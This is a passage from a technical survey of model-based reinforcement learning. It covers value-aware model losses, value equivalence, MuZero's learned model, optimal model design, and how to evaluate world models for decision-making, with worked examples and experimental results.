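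One experiment used 48 models made by adding noise to the true dynamics, with one noise level for the relevant numbers and another for the irrelevant ones. The same planner searched four steps ahead with each model and scored the resulting states with the exact optimal values. Two of the models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The planner reached the goal in 97% of episodes using the one with noise only on irrelevant numbers, as often as with a perfect model, but in 37% using the one with most of its noise on relevant numbers.

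Across the 48 models, the rank correlation between total error and success was −0.32. When Wang and colleagues measured error on only the relevant numbers, it was −0.98. The correlation was also −0.98 when they used the squared difference between the exact values of the predicted and real states, which is essentially the value-aware error with a perfect value function.

Which errors matter also depends on the task. In a second version of the game, an otherwise useless colour bit determined which of two squares was the goal and which was a trap. When the model had noise on that bit, the agent succeeded in 97% of episodes in the original game but only 82% in the new one. When the noise was on another bit, the agent succeeded in 97% of episodes in both games, although the model's total error was slightly larger. A model trained to suit one value function may thus have to relearn parts of the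 world when the goal changes.

The design guarantees some of this, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because the planner uses only the relevant numbers and errors elsewhere cannot affect it. Errors anywhere in the predicted state can affect a critic or reward network that learns from all of it, as the score display in Talvitie's Mini-Golf showed.

The picture changed again when they trained real networks on 20,000 transitions and varied the loss.

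| Training loss | Total error | Error on relevant numbers | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All numbers weighted equally | 0.145 | 0.076 | 75% |
| More weight on key pickups and door openings | 0.128 | 0.043 | 79% |
| More weight on relevant numbers | 0.111 | 0.020 | 35% |
| Relevant numbers only | 0.102 | 0.011 | 4% |

The model trained on only the relevant numbers had the smallest error on those numbers but the worst results. According to Wang and colleagues, its rollouts drifted away from its training data because it had learned nothing about half of its input. Weighting the rare events did slightly better than equal weights, but the difference is within the noise of five training runs.

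Another failure came from rare events. A network was trained on 12,000 random transitions, very few of which were key pickups. When the agent picked up the key, the network predicted 0.19 for "has the key", below the 0.5 needed to open the door. Every simulated path through the door therefore failed, and the agent never reached the goal. The network's average error on that number was small because pickups are so rare. A value-aware loss averaged over the same data would have the same problem, since it can weight an error only if the data contain the event.

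### When the value estimate is wrong

In all of these losses, a value function determines which model errors matter, and early in training that function is mostly wrong. Suppose the warehouse robot has never reached the loading dock and its critic gives every square a value of 0. The value-aware loss is then zero for every model, and VaGraM's weights are all zero too. The model learns nothing about movement, so the robot can't use it to find the dock.

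A critic that is wrong about only one thing can do more lasting damage. If its values do not yet depend on whether a door is open, the model is not trained to predict the door correctly. The door then opens and closes at random in simulated transitions, so training on them does not teach the critic that the door matters, and both errors can persist.

Real transitions can break this circle, because the critic can learn from them what the door does whether or not the model can predict it. Voelcker and colleagues found that VaGraM needed real transitions early on, so they started with no simulated data and raised the simulated share to 95% over the first 40,000 real steps. The later agents train on half real and half simulated next states throughout. By this reasoning, MAD-TD is safer still, because only 5% of its data is simulated.

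The second protection is the ordinary prediction loss that recent agents keep alongside the value-aware one. It trains the model to predict how the environment changes before the critic has learned anything, which is especially useful when rewards are rare. However, the model then spends some of its capacity on details that don't affect the values. The original worst-case loss of Farahmand and colleagues is a third option because it needs no estimate of the values, but it is much less selective about which errors it penalizes.

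Eysenbach and colleagues instead train the model and the policy together on a single objective. Improving either one raises a lower bound on the agent's real return, so the method needs no separate measure of relevance. An agent loosely based on this bound was competitive with earlier model-based methods and did better on some tasks that are hard to explore.

These protections keep a bad value estimate from ruining the model, but they don't make the estimate informative. Wang and colleagues tried to find the relevant numbers in their grid without using the exact values. They fitted a value network using a learned model and measured how much the network's output changed when they altered each number. Between 39% and 42% of the resulting weight fell on numbers that have no effect on the game. The weighted error predicted success no better than total error did, with a rank correlation of −0.24.

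Most of the harm came from treating irrelevant numbers as relevant. With the noisy models, Wang and colleagues could leave out half of the relevant numbers and still rank the models correctly, but including the irrelevant colour bit weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45. The omissions were harmless only because those models had similar noise on all the relevant numbers, which would not be true of a trained network. This is a hard test because rewards in this game are rare and the value network had learned from a flawed model. It also resembles the situation of a Dyna agent early in training, when identifying the relevant numbers would improve its model most.

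## Can the model be trained for control without predicting the next state?

A model can have a value-aware loss of zero even if its predicted states look nothing like the real ones. VaGraM and the ordinary prediction losses in recent agents push predictions towards real states. Other methods allow the mismatch and require only that the model lead to the right values or behaviour. Such a model can be much simpler than its environment, but it depends more on the policies and rewards that shaped it.

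### Value equivalence

Let $T_\pi v$ be the result of one Bellman update to a function $v$ under policy $\pi$ in the real environment:

$$(T_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]$$

Let $\tilde T_\pi$ be the same update with the model's rewards and probabilities. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a model *value equivalent* to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$, if

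$$\tilde T_\pi v = T_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal V$$

The model can be wrong about anything that these updates do not depend on.

Suppose the warehouse robot skids into the left bay half the time and the right bay half the time, but never into the middle one. One value function gives the left, middle and right bays values of 4, 6 and 8. Another, for a different policy, gives them 5, 1 and 5.

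| Model's probabilities (left, middle, right) | Expected value, first function | Expected value, second function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 (correct) | 6 | 5 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 6 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 6 | 1 |

If only the first function is in $\mathcal V$, all three models are value equivalent to the environment, and so is any other model that makes left and right equally likely. With the second function added, a value-equivalent model must also give the middle bay probability 0, so only the correct model qualifies.

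Adding policies to $\Pi$ also narrows the set of value-equivalent models. Suppose "left" leads to a state worth 4 and "right" to one worth 8, and the only policy in $\Pi$ picks each action half the time. A model that swaps the two actions gives the same average, 6, so it is value equivalent, but a robot that used it to pick the better action would wrongly turn left. Adding the policy that always turns left rules out this model.

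Each policy-function pair adds at most one equation per state. With 100 squares and four actions, a transition table has 39,600 free numbers. Four policies (one for each action) and ten linearly independent functions add 4,000 equations, and Grimm and colleagues prove that at most 36,000 numbers then remain free. With 100 linearly independent functions, only the true model satisfies the equations.

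An agent benefits from a model that predicts much less than the full next state. If the agent's value functions are linear in some features, a model that is value equivalent for those features is value equivalent for every value function the agent can represent. An expectation model is enough for planning under the same linearity condition.

Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent training with maximum likelihood on a four-room grid, a ball-catching game and Cart Pole. The agents learned their models from randomly chosen actions and then learned a policy from the model. The functions in $\mathcal V$ were either the values of random policies or functions drawn at random from those the agent could represent. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, and their advantage was clearest where the models were most restricted.

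### Requiring only the right values

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, it includes one that equals the brightness of the warehouse lamp, so the model has to predict the lamp. But no policy has that function as its value, because the lamp never affects reward. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore require only that every policy in $\Pi$ have the same value function in the model as in the environment:

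$$\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi$$

The designer now has to choose only the policies. Even when $\Pi$ contains every policy, many models can qualify, because the lamp can behave in any way in the model. Grimm and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal in any of these models is also optimal in the environment. In a four-room grid, one such model often moved the agent diagonally, which the real grid does not allow, yet every policy still had its correct value in the model.

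The guarantee requires $\Pi$ to contain all deterministic policies, and a grid of 100 squares with four actions has $4^{100}$ of them. If the designer leaves out the only optimal policy, the model may undervalue it. The proper version also constrains only the values that planning converges to. A Dyna agent makes planning updates from unfinished estimates, which are not yet the values of any policy, so individual targets can still be wrong before planning converges.

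### MuZero's model

MuZero is the best-known example of this kind of model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three networks. A representation network turns recent observations into a *hidden state*, a list of numbers. A dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action and returns a reward and the next hidden state. A prediction network turns any hidden state into a policy and a value.

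In training, MuZero takes a stored sequence of play, encodes its starting point, and runs the dynamics network forward for five steps with the actions that the agent really took. Apart from a penalty on large weights, the loss is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5} \Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\Big]$$

Here $r^k$, $v^k$ and $p^k$ are the predicted reward, value and policy after $k$ steps. The targets are the observed reward $u$, a return $z$, and the policy $\pi$ that MuZero's search produced at that point. In board games $z$ is the final result, and in Atari it is several real rewards plus a value from the search. No term compares the hidden state with a real observation.

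Before each move, MuZero uses these networks in a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many action sequences and tries promising actions more often. It ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. It played Go slightly better than AlphaZero, which is given the exact rules, and matched it at chess and shogi. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier agent without a model.

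Search mattered much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero's search with its learned model matched search with the exact rules, even at 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari, the benefit of search levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the policy network did well without any search.

MuZero mainly plans at decision time, so it does not fit Dyna's loop. But its search results also serve as training targets, so model errors can affect the stored policy and values. The MuZero Reanalyze variant is closer to background planning because it repeats the search on stored states to get better targets without new data. With 200 million frames per game, it reached a median of 731%, against 431% for the best model-free agent in the comparison.

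Grimm and colleagues linked this design to their theory in the 2021 paper. They showed that, under a smoothness assumption, minimising a simplified version of the loss also minimises an error in proper value equivalence, but only for the policy that collected the data. They then added value losses for stored past policies, which improved the median Atari score. However, *λ-models* (2023) proves that in a random environment MuZero's value learning need not converge to the right values, even under favourable assumptions.

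### Differentiating through the solved values

Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2021), in *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, train the model directly for the return that the agent earns with it. Their method, optimal model design (OMD), solves

$$\max_{\theta}\; J(\pi_Q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q = B^\theta Q$$

The model's weights are $\theta$, and $B^\theta$ is a Bellman update computed with the model. The constraint requires the action values $Q$ to be fully planned in the model. The policy $\pi_Q$ favours actions with high values, and $J$ is its expected return in the real environment.

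To improve $\theta$, the agent must know how changing it affects $Q$. Tracing that effect through thousands of planning updates would take a lot of computation, but *implicit differentiation* needs only the final solution. Suppose the environment has one state, the model's only weight is the predicted reward $\theta$, and the discount is 0.9. The solved value satisfies $Q - \theta - 0.9\,Q = 0$. Raising $\theta$ by 1 lowers the left side by 1, and raising $Q$ by 1 increases it by 0.1, so $Q$ must rise by 10 to keep the equation true. The slope of $Q$ with respect to $\theta$ is therefore 10, however the agent found $Q$.

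With neural networks, the 0.1 becomes a large matrix that the agent would have to invert. Nikishin and colleagues replaced the inverse with the identity matrix and saw no benefit from the full calculation. In the one-state example, this shortcut would give a slope of 1, which has the right sign but the wrong size. They also replaced the return with the Bellman error of $Q$ on real transitions, because optimising the return took more data.

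The result is a Dyna agent with one change: the model trains on the gradient from this procedure instead of on prediction error.

OMD also has a simpler error bound. The error in the optimal values is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest difference between a real and a simulated Bellman update of the agent's own solution. The simulation lemma has a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, but part of this difference is only in how the bounds are written, because $\epsilon$ can itself contain that factor. With a discount of 0.99, a model that misplaces half a percent of the probability can be wrong by $0.495\,R_{\max}$ in one update, and dividing by 0.01 gives $49.5\,R_{\max}$, the same as the lemma. The OMD bound is lower when the model's errors barely affect the values, and OMD's training pushes the model toward errors of this kind.

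Nikishin and colleagues tested this on Cart Pole with very small models, over 10 runs. OMD earned more reward than a likelihood-trained agent when the model was too small, and it also performed better when they added random numbers to the state. OMD's model had a higher next-state error than an untrained network. In one run, a model with a single hidden unit predicted an almost constant cart velocity and an unrealistic position, yet the agent reached the maximum score of 500. They report similar results on HalfCheetah.

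The comparison with value equivalence supports the theory less well. A model trained to be value equivalent for a fixed set of policies and functions failed once the state contained any distracting numbers. A badly chosen set can evidently be worse than no set, and OMD avoids having to choose one by using the agent's current solution.

### One objective for the model and the policy

Eysenbach and colleagues keep predicting next states but give up accuracy as the goal. Their model and policy both try to raise a lower bound on the logarithm of the real return. For a single step with positive returns $R$, real probabilities $p$ and model probabilities $q$, the bound is

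$$\log \mathbb{E}_p[R] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log R + \log\frac{p}{q}\Big]$$

Suppose the robot is equally likely to skid into a bay worth 4 or a bay worth 8, so the real expected return is 6. With the correct probabilities, the right-hand side is the average of $\log 4$ and $\log 8$, which is $\log 5.66$. A model that gives the bays probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 raises it to $\log 6$. The best model for this objective is therefore optimistic. It weights the real probability of each outcome by its return, and the term $\log(p/q)$ corrects for this bias.

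For longer tasks, the policy's reward at each step is the logarithm of the original reward plus this correction, with suitable discounting. Because $p$ is unknown, the agent trains a classifier to tell real transitions from simulated ones and computes the ratio from the classifier's output.

On a small grid where moves sometimes went in a random direction, the agent learned faster than Q-learning with an exact model, because the agent's learned model made random moves tend towards the goal. In another grid, Eysenbach and colleagues forced the model to make the same prediction for every square in a 3-by-3 block, so it could not represent the obstacles accurately. The correction term kept the policy away from the obstacles, and without it the agent tried to walk through a wall.

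The correction was counterproductive on simulated robots because it penalises the unfamiliar transitions that an agent has to explore. The version used for those tasks drops the correction from the policy's reward, which makes it MBPO with a different way of training the model. This version still fits Dyna's loop, but its model and policy no longer share one objective, and the lower bound no longer applies.

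This version matched MBPO on three Gym tasks. It beat MBPO on all four tasks in ROBEL, a set of robot manipulation tasks with complicated contacts, and beat SAC on two. Eysenbach and colleagues think it probably did better on ROBEL because training against a classifier gave a more accurate model. If so, the ROBEL results are weak evidence on whether training for decisions helps. In a simulated pushing task, the learned model did show the expected optimism. It predicted that the puck would move towards the robot's arm before the arm had touched it.

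*VPFlow* (2026), a more recent agent, learns to reach goals from a fixed dataset by combining value equivalence with background planning. Its model predicts a learned description of the next state, which only needs to have the right value for the current goal. The agent improves a stored policy by maximising the value of these predicted outcomes, while a second loss keeps the policy close to the data.

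### Policies unlike the ones in the data

MuZero's link to value equivalence covers only the policy that collected its data, but planning is useful because it finds other policies. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this matters by comparing the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned. The study trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

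The errors were close to zero over one or two steps but grew steadily with the length of the sequence, even when the sequence followed the agent's own behaviour and was no longer than those used in training. Errors were larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later, which are the policies planning is supposed to find.

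He and colleagues then tested planning with the learned model. To isolate the model's effect, they replaced MuZero's value network with random rollouts inside the model. They also ran a "free" search, without the policy network that normally steers MuZero towards familiar actions. Free search with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When the policy network guided the search, the results were better than the policy network's own in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though the improvement was much smaller than with the exact model. In Breakout, guided search never improved on the policy network.

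The policy network therefore also protects MuZero from its model's errors by keeping the search near actions that the model predicts well. A Dyna agent lacks this protection unless its designer adds some, such as short rollouts or a penalty for straying from the training data. These experiments used MuZero without extra prediction losses. The complete agent, with its value network, did substantially better than the policy network alone.

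One response is to keep a prediction loss alongside the other losses. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder that reconstructs the real observation from the hidden state. For Atari they also added a loss that pulls each simulated hidden state towards the encoding of the real later observation. The agent's strength changed little. It rose by 89 Elo points in Go, while the average score fell from 383 to 359 in Breakout and rose from 3,733 to 4,529 in Ms. Pac-Man.

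The decoder also showed that the model's predictions stayed close to the real game over long simulations in Go and Gomoku, but went wrong in the Atari games after about five steps, the number it was trained to predict. This fits the earlier finding that a longer search helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari. Guei and colleagues found that search could compensate for some of these errors, though very large search trees made play worse.

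### New rewards

A robot rewarded only for reaching the loading dock may learn a value-equivalent model that leaves out a nearby vehicle's battery charge. If its owner starts rewarding it for charging the vehicle, that model is no use for the new task. With a model that predicts the whole next state, the robot could keep the dynamics and learn only the new reward.

Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, measured how much of the state a value target can teach. The test used a model like DreamerV3 and images that depended on four hidden numbers, along with a distracting pattern. A simple readout recovered the four numbers from the model's state with an $R^2$ of 0.10 (1 would be perfect) when the model had to predict one value, and 0.765 when it had to predict all four. The model learned exactly as many of the numbers as it had independent targets, from one to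 four. Giving one target more weight in the loss would not have helped it learn more of them.

These targets were linear by construction, and a real value function may carry more information. Vakalis also found that one reward was enough when the model could learn the four numbers by reconstructing each image. The shortage affects only information that no other part of the training supplies. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) points out that MuZero and the value-aware methods do not address whether the values they fit determine a unique model.

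Prediction losses help with unfamiliar surroundings more than with unfamiliar rewards. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested three such losses with MuZero: reconstructing images, recognising which later image belongs to a given state, and predicting the model's own later states. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, MuZero played unseen levels better with these losses than without. Even without them, MuZero beat earlier methods that trained on over six times as many frames.

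In Meta-World, a robot arm must do new things with similar objects. After training on 45 tasks, the agents had to learn tasks with unfamiliar reward functions, and the same additions helped much less. An agent may know how objects move and still need experience to learn which movements a new task rewards. The optimistic models of Eysenbach and colleagues did better than one might expect with new goals, though only in a small grid. They sped up learning on difficult goals similar to the original and did not slow it on unrelated ones.

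### Rules that the data do not contain

Changing the loss can't help if the data don't contain what the model needs to learn. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies this with models written as code. Given a description and some sample transitions, a language model writes a program that simulates the environment. A planner uses the program if it reproduces the samples.

In one task, a cart could collect a small reward on the left or a larger one on the right, but a wall that the description left out blocked the way to the right. If a random episode hits the wall with probability $r$, the chance that $N$ independent episodes all miss it is

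$$(1-r)^N$$

For the most distant wall, $r$ was 0.0024, so 100 episodes would miss it about 79% of the time. Both the correct program and one without the wall then fit the samples perfectly, so no loss that compares models only on those samples can distinguish them, whether it measures prediction error or value error. Using the faulty program, the planner drove the cart into the wall in every episode and lost almost all of the reward it could have earned.

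The missing rule can still come from other sources, such as a better description or the language model's prior knowledge. In the tests, five programs contained a guessed rule that their samples could not disprove, and some of these guesses were wrong. When the samples included contact with a wall or similar barrier along one dimension, GPT-5.x, an earlier generation of OpenAI's models, wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. None of 156 programs recovered the rule for blocked regions in two dimensions, although the samples included contact with the region.

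In the cart example, an online Dyna agent would hit the wall and add the collision to its data, which could correct its model. Like the agents that missed Sutton's shortcut, it might never discover the opposite error, a wall that exists only in the model. An offline agent cannot collect new data to correct either error.

### Judging a model by its intended use

If a model needs to be right only for certain policies and rewards, its designers should state which ones. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose this standard for models that guide robots and other agents acting in physical surroundings. Many recent models of this kind generate video, and researchers often judge them by how realistic the video looks. Yu and colleagues argue that realistic video cannot support a claim that a model is good for planning.

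One proposal is for researchers to declare a "decision contract" that lists the policies, value functions and outcomes for which the model should be accurate. The evidence for the model then has to match its use. A model used to compare policies should rank them in the same order as the real environment does. A model used for planning should predict what happens under actions that differ from those in the data. If a policy will train inside the model, as in Dyna, researchers should also measure how far the policy exploits the model's errors and how much the policy improves in the real environment.

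Under this standard, MuZero's model could count as accurate for policies close to its own and still fail on policies it has not yet learned. The same goes for OMD's Cart Pole model, which worked for its one task but predicted the cart's position badly.

Yu and colleagues do not offer a new way to train models. If their tests sample the environment at random, they can miss a rare rule for the same reason the training data did. Aguilar Martín found that even a provably informative acceptance test covered only about 2% of the situations in which the faulty planner consulted its model. For a Dyna agent, more useful test data come from running the policy that planning produced, since that policy goes where the model predicts the highest return.
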